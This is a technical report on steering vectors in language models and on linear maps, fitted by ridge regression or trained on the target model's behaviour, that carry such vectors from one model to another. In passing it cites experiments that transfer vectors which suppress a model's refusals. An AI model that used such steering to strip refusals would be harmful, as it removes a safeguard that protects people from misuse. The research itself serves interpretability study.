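# Linear maps that carry steering vectors from one language model to another

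## Steering vectors and why they cannot be copied between models

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state, while the model runs, to change what it writes. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes steering as a way of adapting a finished model, alongside fine-tuning, which alters the model's weights, and prompting, which alters its input. Steering needs no retraining, and its effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. But a vector works only in the model that produced it. Several groups have tried to remove this restriction with a linear map, a matrix W that turns a vector from one model (the source model) into a vector for another (the target model).

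### The residual stream and the recipe for a vector

Almost all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a learned embedding of the token. Each layer adds its output to this vector. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model's width, d, is the number of coordinates in the vector. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta that much of the steering literature uses, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). In this report, h is the residual stream vector at one token and one layer.

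Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space, and that how far the state extends along that direction gives the strength of the concept. Braun distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are represented this way at least approximately, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all are. He judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, but steering only needs the weak form to hold for the behaviour someone wants to change.

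Suppose the aim is a model that answers in French. The usual recipe is a difference of means. Run the model on French text and on the same text in English, record h at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over the French text) − (mean of h over the English text)

Anything the two sets share, such as subject matter, largely cancels, leaving roughly the direction from English to French. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) built their French vector this way from 100 paired passages of EuroParl, a multilingual corpus of European Parliament proceedings.

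For behaviours less visible than language, researchers mostly use multiple-choice questions. In one question from a standard set, the choice is between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The researcher appends the impatient answer to one copy of the question and the patient answer to another, records h at the answer letter in both, and averages the differences over many such questions to get a vector for short-sightedness. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) named this version Contrastive Activation Addition. It does not need much data. For most of the 36 behaviours Braun examined, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500.

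To steer, one adds the vector back in at the same layer as the model generates text:

h′ = h + α v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and α is the steering strength. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) explains that dividing by the length makes α comparable across vectors. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour. (Many papers skip the division and add λv, which is equivalent, with α = λ‖v‖.) Steering has little effect if α is too small, and the text becomes incoherent if α is too large, perhaps because the later layers receive states unlike any that occurred in training. Moderate strengths can also have side effects. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that adding a language vector at every token makes the model worse at predicting text in other languages.

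Chen and colleagues set the component of h along v to its average value on French text, instead of adding a fixed amount. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this raised the share of replies in French from 1% to 83% on 163 prompts, none of which asked for French.

### Two obstacles to copying

The first obstacle to using the French vector in another model is width. A vector with 4,096 entries cannot be added to a stream with 2,048. Cutting the vector short, or padding it with zeros if the second model is wider, would help only if coordinates in the same position, such as the 17th in each model, were related.

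Even when two models have the same width, a steering vector copied from one generally does not work in the other. Let R be any rotation of the d-dimensional space. If we replace every matrix A that receives the stream as input with ARᵀ, and every matrix B that adds to the stream with RB, each state h becomes Rh and each layer computes ARᵀRh = Ah, as before. (The normalisation steps between layers do not prevent this in models such as Llama, because they divide a state by its length, which a rotation preserves, and we can first fold their per-coordinate gains into the next matrix.) The rotated model writes exactly the same text as the original, but a steering vector from one is wrong for the other.

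The training text does not favour one set of axes over another, so two runs with different random starting weights need not end up with the same set. Common optimisers do have some effect on the axes because they adjust each coordinate separately, but nothing makes a given coordinate play the same role in both runs.

If the two models' axes are unrelated, a steering vector copied unchanged points in a random direction in the target model. Its cosine with the right direction is typically around 1/√d in size for a model of width d, or 1/64 at a width of 4,096, and is as likely to be negative as positive. Getting the intended push along the French direction would take a push about 64 times as large overall, and nearly all of it would go into directions unrelated to French. The text would turn to gibberish long before the push was large enough to make it French.

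The rotation argument gives only the minimum difference between two models. Separately trained models might also stretch some features, split others or lack them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. If that is right, directions have similar relations to one another in both models, and mostly the axes differ. This rules out copying vectors directly but makes it more likely that a map between the models exists. Copying can still work between a base model and its fine-tuned version, which largely share their axes because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights.

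### What the map has to do, and who would want it

The task is to find a matrix W, with as many rows as the target's width and as many columns as the source's, such that Wv changes the target's behaviour in the same way that v changes the source's. If v makes the source answer in French, Wv must make the target answer in French too, and a numerical resemblance between Wv and some other vector is not enough.

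A linear map W suits the mean-difference recipe because W(a − b) = Wa − Wb. If W maps the source model's states onto the target's states for the same text, it also maps differences between source states onto the corresponding differences between target states, and v is an average of such differences. The usual method therefore fits W by regression on states that the two models produce on the same general text, then applies it to any steering vector. This makes W general, but the fitting never involves the concept being transferred. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that a transferred direction can work only to the extent that both models encode the concept along directions that the map matches up. A matrix between spaces of different width has no inverse, so mapping vectors back to the source model requires a separate fit.

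Transfer is useful when something valuable exists for only one model. Someone may have published a vector without the examples behind it, or the labelled data may be private. A person who has the contrasting examples has less need for transfer, because they can run them through the target model and apply the mean-difference recipe, which takes little compute. This produces a native vector, meaning one made in the target itself.

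The best case for transfer is probably labelled features. Interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a state down into thousands of separate features, and then work out what each feature stands for. Both steps take a lot of work. Chen and colleagues estimate that training a sparse autoencoder from scratch on Pythia-160m, a small research model, takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, while fitting maps between it and the smaller Pythia-70m takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵, less than a fiftieth as many. Neither figure includes the computation needed to collect the states. The transferred autoencoder also needed further training before it matched one made for the larger model, so the actual saving was much smaller than the difference between these figures.

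### Where the idea comes from

In 2013 Mikolov, Le and Sutskever trained word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on the words that appear near it, separately for different languages. The resulting spaces had no common axes, for the same reason that two language models have none. They used a bilingual dictionary as a list of paired points and fitted a matrix by least squares from one space to the other. They could then translate a word outside the dictionary by mapping its vector and finding the nearest word in the other language. Later papers applied this idea to steering, with the models' shared vocabulary in place of the dictionary. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) fits a linear map H from the target's word embeddings to the source's and uses it to convert a steering matrix M into HᵀMH. This transferred steering from GPT-2-large to models with between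 124 million and 6 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) did something similar for steering vectors, using a least-squares map between unembedding vectors. Vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 steered the 8B version, in most cases with trends like those of the original vectors.

The method also draws on model stitching. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), working on image recognition, joined the front of one network to the back of another through a trained linear layer and checked whether the hybrid still recognised images. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) later used stitching to compare what networks learn: if a simple layer is enough to join two networks, they presumably encode information in similar ways. Chen and colleagues fitted such layers between the residual streams of language models and used them to transfer steering vectors.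 However, stitching is judged by the hybrid's overall performance, which could be good even if the layer distorts the one direction that a steering vector needs.

### Native vectors often fail too

Many steering vectors work poorly even in their own model, and a perfect map would not fix them. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made mean-difference vectors for 40 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They tried seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the preference for the target answer rose with strength. For many behaviours, the preference hardly changed. In several datasets, adding the vector made the behaviour less likely for almost half the inputs. Some vectors also worked better when the target answer had a particular label, such as "A" rather than "B", although the researchers had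 balanced the labels in the training examples. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar problems on 36 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all samples, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

The most likely explanation is that for some behaviours the individual differences point in many directions, so their average represents none of them well. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a version of this on six models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of v by the total variance within the two sets of examples, and found that this ratio correlated with steerability at r = 0.76. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) looked at 50 behaviours and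 found no relation between the size of the separation and steering success (R² = 0.002).

These results conflict less than they seem to. The null result concerns the raw size of the gap, and even a wide gap separates two clusters poorly if both are very spread out. The studies also measured different outcomes. Bhattarai and Alhanai scored the model's preference between two fixed answers, while the other study scored how strongly the trait showed in the model's responses. The ratio may predict little beyond success on multiple-choice questions.

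Tan and colleagues found that steerability depends much more on the dataset than on the model, so a behaviour that resists steering in the source model will often resist it in the target, whichever map is used. The target's native vector is also an unreliable standard for judging a transferred one. In Gemma-2-2B, the native French vector produced French in 83% of replies, and a vector that Chen and colleagues transferred from the larger Gemma-2-9B did so in 77%. In Gemma-2-9B, however, the native vector produced French in only 9% of replies, while the one transferred from the 2B model reached 69%. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese showed the same reversal. The larger model evidently had a usable direction for French that the standard method missed.

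The ratio of transferred to native performance can therefore make a map look better than it is when the native vector is weak. It is also uninformative when both vectors fail. The native Latvian vector worked in half of the 2B model's replies, but in the 9B model the native and transferred vectors both scored zero. The transferred vector may have failed because the map was bad or because this kind of steering does not move the 9B model towards Latvian.

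## Fitting the map by regression on paired activations

A researcher fits W once for each pair of models. To move a steering vector, they then multiply it by W, rescale it and search again for the steering strength. Fitting W is the hard part, because regression is most accurate along the directions in which the states vary most, and a steering vector may point in a different direction.

### Choosing the text and pairing the states

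Researchers usually fit the map on general text similar to the models' training data. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* uses ten million tokens of The Pile, a public text collection, for base models. For models further trained to follow instructions, it replaces a third of this text with real chat conversations. Chen and colleagues used 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and left out all special tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a chat.

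Leaving out the markers may have made the map work less well for some vectors. When Chen and colleagues moved vectors for following formatting instructions between the chat versions of two Gemma models, the results were much weaker than for languages. They had computed these vectors at the last token of a chat prompt, just after several markers, and they suspect that the map could not reproduce the kind of states that never arise when the models read OpenWebText. The vectors were probably also noisy, since some came from only about ten pairs of examples.

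A map also tends to fit ordinary text better than the text that defines a concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits maps between three models from different families on Wikipedia sentences. Their R², the share of the target states' variance that a map predicts, was between 0.48 and 0.70 on new Wikipedia sentences, but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the question-and-answer texts and reviews used for truthfulness and sentiment. Fitting on the concept texts would presumably narrow this gap, but anyone who has them could make a native vector instead.

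If the two models share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, each token's state in one model can be paired with the state at the same position in the other, so a passage of 512 tokens gives 512 pairs. With different tokenizers, one model might split "unsteerable" into two tokens and the other into four, after which the positions no longer match. The simplest remedy is to keep only the last token of each text. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) does this for models from three families. Each token in these models can draw only on earlier ones, so only the last state has access to the whole prompt.

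Using only the last token yields just one pair of activations per text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* doubles the number of pairs by running each sentence twice, once in full and once cut off halfway. This probably also makes the last tokens more varied, since a map fitted only on the ends of sentences would be based mostly on activations at full stops. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead aligns activations across tokenizers with a procedure called semantic window expansion.

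### Choosing the layers

W connects one layer of the source to one layer of the target. The common rule is to pair layers at equal relative depth. If the source has L_S layers and the target has L_T, the rule pairs target layer ℓ_T with source layer ℓ_T × L_S/L_T, rounded down. *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) pairs layers this way and fits a linear converter for each pair. The rule needs no data, but it assumes that both models reach the same stage of processing at the same fraction of their depth.

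Chen and colleagues instead measured the correspondence between layers, using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to compare a fixed layer in the smaller model with every layer of the larger one. SVCCA first reduces each model's states to their main directions of variation. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each model, along which the positions of the same tokens correlate most strongly, repeats this for further pairs, and averages the correlations. They chose the layer with the highest average. An invertible linear transformation of the reduced states does not change the score, so SVCCA suits a method that fits an arbitrary matrix. However, the first step discards directions with little variance, so two layers can score well even if they disagree along the direction of a particular steering vector.

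For the Gemma-2 models, SVCCA paired layer 20 of 26 with layer 33 of 42, which is at nearly the same relative depth. For two Pythia models, it paired layer 3 of 6 with layer 4 of 12, which clearly departs from the rule of matching layers by relative depth.

Another option is to search for layers at which steering works. For vectors that suppress refusals, *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* tries various layers and steering strengths in both models, and fits a map only after finding a layer that works in each. This requires a native vector in the target, so it suits an experiment better than an application. The same paper recommends using layers at similar relative depth, but its training details list layer 20 for both Gemma-2 models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller and 48% of the way through the larger. Its vectors still transferred, so the exact choice of layers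 may not matter much, perhaps because each layer only adds to the residual stream and neighbouring layers have similar states. Sudakov and colleagues avoid choosing layers by learning how much each source layer should contribute to each target layer.

### The ridge solution

We now have n pairs of states, h_S from the source and h_T from the target. The fit looks for the W and b that minimise

(1/n) Σ ‖W h_S + b − h_T‖² + λ‖W‖²

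The sum runs over the pairs, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. This is ordinary least squares when λ = 0 and ridge regression when λ > 0. Ridge regression gives a smaller W but a slightly worse fit.

Whatever W is, the best offset is b = μ_T − Wμ_S, where μ_S and μ_T are the average states. We can therefore find W from deviations around the averages, using two covariance matrices:

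C_SS = (1/n) Σ (h_S − μ_S)(h_S − μ_S)ᵀ

C_TS = (1/n) Σ (h_T − μ_T)(h_S − μ_S)ᵀ

C_SS has d_S rows and columns and describes how the source's coordinates vary together. C_TS has d_T rows and d_S columns and describes how each target coordinate varies with each source coordinate. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives W(C_SS + λI) = C_TS, where I is the identity matrix, and so

W = C_TS (C_SS + λI)⁻¹

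A program can add up both matrices while the models run, without storing the states. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with widths of 2,304 and 3,584, the matrices have about 5 million and 8 million entries. An ordinary computer can solve the equation in seconds.

Along a direction in which the source's states hardly vary, the inverse in ordinary least squares divides by a tiny variance, which greatly amplifies any noise in C_TS. Adding the penalty λ to every variance prevents this. However, λ is measured in units of variance, and variances differ greatly between models. At the layers that *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses, a typical state has a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A penalty of λ = 1 could suppress most directions in Llama and have no noticeable effect in Gemma.

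One solution is to try several values of λ and keep the one whose map best predicts the target's states on held-out text, as that paper does with 3,200 texts. Another is to calculate λ from the data. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), which maps between languages rather than models, sets λ to 1% of the average variance of the source's coordinates. Neither method uses the steering vector to choose λ.

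### What ridge does to a steering vector

A two-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that the source's states have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and that the target is an exact rotated copy, h_T = R h_S. The right map is then R. Since C_TS = R C_SS, the ridge solution with λ = 1 is

W = R C_SS (C_SS + I)⁻¹ = R × diag(100/101, 1/2)

where diag(…) is the matrix that multiplies the two axes by the two numbers. The fit recovers the rotation, but first scales the axes by 0.990 and 0.5. The steering vector v = (1, 1) should land on R(1, 1) and lands on R(0.990, 0.5) instead, about 18 degrees off. Rescaling cannot correct this, because the error is in the direction.

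Ridge multiplies the part of v along each eigenvector of C_SS by e/(e + λ), where e is the variance in that direction, so the parts along low-variance directions shrink most. If v lay exactly along the second axis, it would only get shorter, and rescaling would restore its length. But real steering vectors also have some component along high-variance directions, and even a small one can dominate the mapped vector. With λ = 100, the vector (0.1, 1) lies almost entirely along the second axis, but W sends it to R(0.050, 0.0099), which is 73 degrees from the correct direction.

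R² can stay high despite this error. In the example with λ = 1, the map still predicts 99.7% of the variance in the target's states, because nearly all of that variance lies along the first axis. The 1% rule would set λ to about 0.5 here and reduce the error from 18 degrees to 11. Choosing λ on held-out text could increase the error, because if the states contain noise, heavy shrinkage along the second axis may predict them best even though it distorts the mapped v.

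How much variance a direction has also depends on the text. English web pages hardly ever move a model's state from English towards Czech, so they provide little information for fitting the map in that direction. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that vectors for languages more common in OpenWebText tended to transfer better. Between the two Gemma-2 models, German vectors transferred almost without loss, while Czech ones worked in at most 2% of replies, although the native Czech vectors worked in 42% and 55%. Both models evidently have a usable Czech direction, so the problem is probably in the map. Low variance in the fitting text could explain this, as could a difference in how the two models represent rarer languages. Refitting the map with Czech text included would help distinguish between these explanations.

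Noise can distort a vector even without a penalty. Suppose that a direction in the source and its counterpart in the target both have variance 1, but the correlation between them is 0.5. Least squares then gives a slope of 0.5, so the map halves the part of the vector that lies along this direction. A well-matched direction keeps nearly its full length. A vector that combines the two will therefore turn towards the well-matched one, and collecting more data won't prevent this.

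### How much data the fit needs

The ridge formula gives an answer even for a single pair, but the resulting map may discard most of v. Each row of W is a separate regression that predicts one target coordinate from d_S source coordinates, so n has to exceed d_S, not the total number of entries in W.

After centering, n source states span at most n − 1 dimensions, so if n is no larger than d_S, the data have no variance along some direction u. Changing Wu would not change any of the fitted predictions, so the data determine W only on the span of the centered training states. Among maps that give the same predictions, ridge regression chooses the smallest W. This makes Wu = 0, so W maps the part of v orthogonal to the span to zero.

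The published fits range from far above this threshold to well below it. The table includes one source model from each paper. It counts each paired token as one pair, or each text as one pair if the researchers used only the last token.

| Work | Pairs | Source model (width) | Pairs per source dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | up to 23 million | Gemma-2-2B (2,304) | about 10,000 |
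| *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* | 10 million | Gemma-2-2B (2,304) | about 4,300 |
| *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* | 12,800 | Llama-3.1-8B (4,096) | about 3 |
| Sudakov and colleagues | up to 1,030 | Llama-3.1-8B (4,096) | about 0.25 |

These counts somewhat overstate how much independent data the larger sets contain, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and much of their context. Ten million tokens in passages of 512 come from only about 20,000 passages. Even so, the first two fits almost certainly have enough data.

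Estimation error is still large when the number of pairs is just above the threshold. If the pairs were independent and the states Gaussian, estimating W by ordinary least squares would increase the unexplained variance on new text by a fraction of about d_S/(n − d_S). This is 47% for 12,800 pairs and a width of 4,096, but 0.02% for ten million pairs and a width of 2,304. The first fit needs a substantial penalty, which distorts low-variance directions, while the second needs almost none.

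Sudakov and colleagues used LIMA, a small and varied set of 1,030 training conversations, and took their validation data from the same set. In a regression at a single layer with Llama-3.1-8B as the source, the training activations would span at most a quarter of the source's dimensions. Projecting a random vector onto that span would give a cosine of about 0.5 with the original, an error of 60 degrees. A real steering vector should do better because it is a difference between activations, and the training activations cover the most variable directions first.

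Their own method eases the shortage by using one feature map for all layers, so each conversation supplies many pairs. They compared it with several alternatives, two of which used the same relative-depth pairing of layers. One of these, Command-V, fitted a separate linear regression for each pair of layers, while the other used a shared feature map. Command-V scored lower on all the measures, which were based on whether a mapped state has the right nearest neighbours among the target's real states. The shared map also contained a small nonlinear network, so the amount of data may explain only part of the difference.

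### When gradient descent replaces the formula

For an affine map and squared error, the closed form gives the exact optimum, but many researchers instead use gradient descent, which starts from an arbitrary W and improves it in small steps. Gradient descent is necessary when the formula does not cover the objective or the map. Sudakov and colleagues train their layer weights and their nonlinear feature map together, which rules out a closed form. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* gives its objective as the average length of the error, not its square, which also has no closed form. This objective reduces the influence of a few extremely long states, which are common at the first token of a text. Gradient descent is also useful when mapping many layers at once makes the covariance matrix too large to invert.

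On the plain squared error, gradient descent approaches the same solution as the formula, but faster along directions with more variance. If W starts at zero and each step has size η, then after k steps W has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − 2ηe)ᵏ of that solution along a direction with variance e. In the two-axis example, if η is set so that each step halves the remaining error along the first axis, W reaches 99% of the solution along that axis after 7 steps, but only 3% along the second. The second axis takes about 138 steps to reach 50%. Stopping there gives almost the same W as ridge regression with λ = 1, so stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty.

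In practice, researchers use the Adam optimiser or its variant AdamW, which set a separate step size for each entry of W, so this formula describes them only loosely. Chen and colleagues ran Adam over their data twice and judged that enough for convergence. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* uses four passes of AdamW, which also pulls the weights towards zero, much as ridge does. A flat loss curve is weak evidence that a map has converged, because low-variance directions contribute little to the loss.

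Chen and colleagues needed gradient descent because they trained two maps together. U(h) = W_U h + b_U goes up from the smaller model to the larger, and D(h) = W_D h + b_D goes down. Taking the smaller model as the source, their loss for one token is

‖U(h_S) − h_T‖² + ‖D(h_T) − h_S‖² + β‖D(U(h_S)) − h_S‖² + β‖U(D(h_T)) − h_T‖²

with each squared error averaged over the coordinates. The first two terms are ordinary regressions in the two directions. The other two penalise the maps for failing to undo each other, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper calls it α, which here stands for steering strength.) After trying several values, they used β = 1 throughout.

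Mapping a state from the smaller model to the larger one and back can in principle recover every state exactly. The reverse round trip cannot, because it passes through a space with fewer dimensions. For example, mapping from Gemma-2-9B to the 2B model and back preserves at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions. Chen and colleagues wanted the maps to invert each other mainly for transferring sparse autoencoders. A transferred autoencoder maps the larger model's state to the smaller model's space, applies the original autoencoder and maps the result back, so any failure of inversion adds to its error.

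Steering uses only one of the two maps, but the penalty still affects that map. In the earlier example of two directions with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, separate regressions give a slope of 0.5 each way, so a round trip keeps only a quarter of the original distance. Minimising the joint loss with β = 1 raises both slopes to about 0.88. The maps then predict individual states less well, but they shrink a poorly matched direction much less, which should help preserve the direction of a steering vector with a component along it.

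Chen and colleagues fit the maps by regression to save computation. Regression needs only saved activations, whereas training the maps on next-token prediction would require backpropagating through the second half of both models at every step. They found that squared error aligned the models well enough.

### Moving the vector

The fitted map includes an offset b, which it needs for predicting whole states. A steering vector is a difference between states, and there the offset cancels. If the source's state moves from h to h + v, the predicted target state moves by

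(W(h + v) + b) − (Wh + b) = Wv

The offset b also cancels when the steering vector is a difference of means, because both averages receive the same b. Chen and colleagues therefore map steering vectors with the matrix alone. They keep the offset when mapping the biases of a sparse autoencoder, because those biases depend on where the states lie as well as on directions.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* writes the mapped vector as Av + p, where A is the matrix and p the offset. If the experiments followed this formula, every transferred vector contained the same offset p, whatever the behaviour. The resulting error depends on the length of p compared with Av. If the two are equally long and at right angles, Av + p points 45 degrees away from Av. Two behaviours whose Av vectors are at right angles to each other would then have transferred vectors with a cosine of 0.5, because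 both contain p. Mapping −v would give −Av + p, which is at right angles to Av + p instead of opposite to it. The size of v would also affect the direction of the result, since halving v halves Av but leaves p unchanged.

The transferred vectors in that paper steered the larger model much as its own did, so the offset p was probably small, or the code left it out. Steering with p alone would be a simple check. If that changes the model's behaviour, the offset is contributing to the result.

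The length of Wv means little. Ridge shrinks some directions more than others, and the two models may work at very different scales. The usual practice is to divide Wv by its length and choose the strength afresh. One way to make strengths more comparable is to set the push as a fraction of the state's own length:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Wv/‖Wv‖

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) uses this form for a direction that shortens Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning. In that model α = 1, so the added vector is as long as the state, but Vitenko adds it only at paragraph breaks. For each larger Qwen3 model, he maps the direction, renormalises it and chooses α using a set of development problems.

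Even a steering strength set as a fraction of the state's length does not have the same effect in every model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measures how much adding a vector changes next-token predictions on neutral sentences. Adding a vector 10% as long as the state changed Gemma-3-12B's predictions roughly a hundred times as much as Llama's or Qwen's, so the paper uses about 1% for Gemma. It then compares native and transferred vectors at strengths that change these predictions equally, so that neither looks better merely because it was applied more strongly.

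Choosing the steering strength can require some of the data that transfer was meant to avoid. Chen and colleagues' steering method needs the average position of French text along the vector, which they recompute by running French text through the target model. With the English versions of the same passages, they could have computed a native vector in the target. Another way to set the strength is to limit how much steering disturbs the model on neutral text. This requires no examples of the behaviour, but it only shows how strong the steering can be without harming other predictions. Testing in the target is still needed to show whether that strength produces the behaviour.

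## Training the map through the target model's behaviour

A researcher can train W directly on the target model's behaviour by steering the target with Wv, measuring how likely the desired answers become, and adjusting W to make them more likely. With regression, the researcher finds out whether Wv changes the target's behaviour only after fitting W.

### The loss and its cost

The researcher freezes the target's weights and picks a layer, a strength α and a source vector v. Each prompt x comes with a desired answer y, such as a reply in French. The loss is

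L(W) = −(1/N) Σ log p(y | x, αWv) + γ (1/M) Σ KL( p(· | z) ‖ p(· | z, αWv) )

Here p(y | x, αWv) is the probability of y after x when the researcher adds αWv to the target model's residual stream. The first sum runs over N prompts with their answers. The second runs over M pieces of neutral text z, and its KL divergence measures how far the steered next-token predictions are from the unsteered ones. The second term penalises side effects, with weight γ.

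Harmless requests can serve as the neutral text for a vector that suppresses refusals, because the vector should change little on them. But a French vector is supposed to change the predictions on English text, so the two terms conflict and γ has to be small.

The desired answers are easy to collect if the target model can already produce the behaviour when asked. For example, one can tell the model to answer in French, save its answers, and train W to make those answers likely without the instruction.

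Each training step requires a backward pass from the output down to the steered layer. The layers below need no backward pass, and their states can be saved because the vector is added above them. For Gemma-2-9B steered at layer 33 of 42, running the later layers forwards and backwards takes roughly 10 billion operations per token, about 300 times as many as a regression update on saved states. The total may still be modest, since behavioural training can work with hundreds of examples, while the larger regressions use millions of tokens.

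### What one vector can teach the map

Let u = Wv be the mapped vector, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to u. W affects the loss only through u. Raising the entry in row i and column j of W by a small ε raises u_i by εv_j, which changes the loss by εg_iv_j. The gradient for W is therefore the matrix gvᵀ, and a step of size η replaces W with W − ηgvᵀ. The vector g changes from step to step, but v does not, so after any number of steps

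W = W₀ + qvᵀ

where W₀ is the starting matrix and q is −η times the sum of all the g's. A map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B has about 8 million entries, but training on one vector has chosen only the 3,584 numbers in q.

Now take v to have length 1, and apply the trained map to a second unit vector v′:

Wv′ = W₀v′ + (v · v′)q

If v′ is orthogonal to v, training does not change the map's output for v′. If their cosine is 0.1, the output for v′ changes by a tenth as much as the output for v. The change is in the same direction q, whatever v′ represents. If v is the French vector and v′ the Italian one, any overlap between them adds some of the correction for French to the mapped Italian vector.

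For a single behaviour, training W is equivalent to training a vector of d_T numbers directly in the target, because each step changes u to u − ηg, the ordinary update for such a vector. If W₀ is zero, replacing the source vector with a random unit vector would give the same u at every step, so success on that behaviour would be no evidence of transfer.

The direct method is also simpler. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) freezes a model and trains a steering vector, starting from zero, on next-token loss. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes that one example can be enough to learn a vector this way.

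The rank-one result is exact only for plain gradient descent. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each entry in gvᵀ, and its later steps need not have rank one. Adam can therefore change the map's output for a vector orthogonal to v, but the change is arbitrary because the training data contain nothing about the second behaviour.

### Testing on held-out vectors

A behaviourally trained map is worth having only if it also works for vectors outside its training set. With m training vectors, the result becomes

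W = W₀ + q₁v₁ᵀ + … + q_mv_mᵀ

and a new vector receives a mixture of the q's, weighted by its overlap with each v. This could be real generalisation. Suppose the source's vectors for French, Spanish and Portuguese all contain a common part that leads away from English. Training on these three could teach the map where that part belongs in the target, and the Italian vector would benefit.

Good performance on the training behaviours does not show that W captures a real correspondence between the two models' vectors. If the source vectors are linearly independent, some W maps each of them to any chosen target vector. A source model of width 2,304 can have up to 2,304 linearly independent vectors, so W could fit dozens of behaviours perfectly even if the source vectors were matched to the wrong behaviours.

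To test whether the map W works on behaviours it wasn't trained on, the researcher sets some behaviours aside, trains W on the rest, and maps the held-out vectors without further training. Closely related behaviours should stay on the same side of the split. If W is trained on Spanish and tested on Italian, for example, success with Italian may only reflect the training on Spanish. After mapping the vectors, the researcher chooses a strength for each one on development prompts and measures the behaviour on new prompts.

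*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tests maps fitted without a behavioural loss by steering with held-out concepts. It compares the mapped vector with the target's own vector, a random direction, and the output of a rotation fitted after shuffling the concept pairs between the models. For a behaviourally trained map, it is also useful to compare against the regression map, to see whether behavioural training added anything, and against a vector trained directly in the target, to see how much steering was possible.

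### Trained against extracted vectors

The possible gain from behavioural training is easier to judge with native vectors, which need no map. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared trained and extracted vectors on nine behaviours in 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They trained one vector per layer, added at every token, on 400 instructions for 200 steps. The same model wrote the desired answers for the four style behaviours under a system prompt, and a fixed rule supplied them for the other five.

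The extracted vectors came from three methods: the difference of means, the main direction of variation among the individual differences, and the shift in the model's state when the prompt contains examples. The researchers tried each method at the best single layer and at every layer, for six variants in total. They chose the steering strengths on 200 held-out instructions and scored all the vectors on another 800. For each run, they reported the extracted variant that did best on those 800, which favours extraction. The trained vectors still averaged 0.68, against 0.17 for the extracted ones.

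| Behaviour | Trained | Best extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Answer in French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Answer as a pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Answer as a grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Copy the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Return the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Echo the input if a condition holds | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Replace the first letter by a cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Look up a word in a fixed table | 0.86 | 0.04 |

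The averages mix different scores. For French, the pirate and the critic, the score is the steered answer's word overlap with the model's answer under the system prompt, minus the unsteered answer's overlap. The trained vectors learned to imitate such answers, while an extracted vector that produced good French in different words would score poorly. This may partly explain why extraction scores 0.01 on French, although Chen and colleagues' native French vector worked in 83% of Gemma-2-2B's replies. For bullet points, whose format a program checks directly, the two methods tie. The gaps are widest on copying the input and returning its last word, which are unusual uses of steering.

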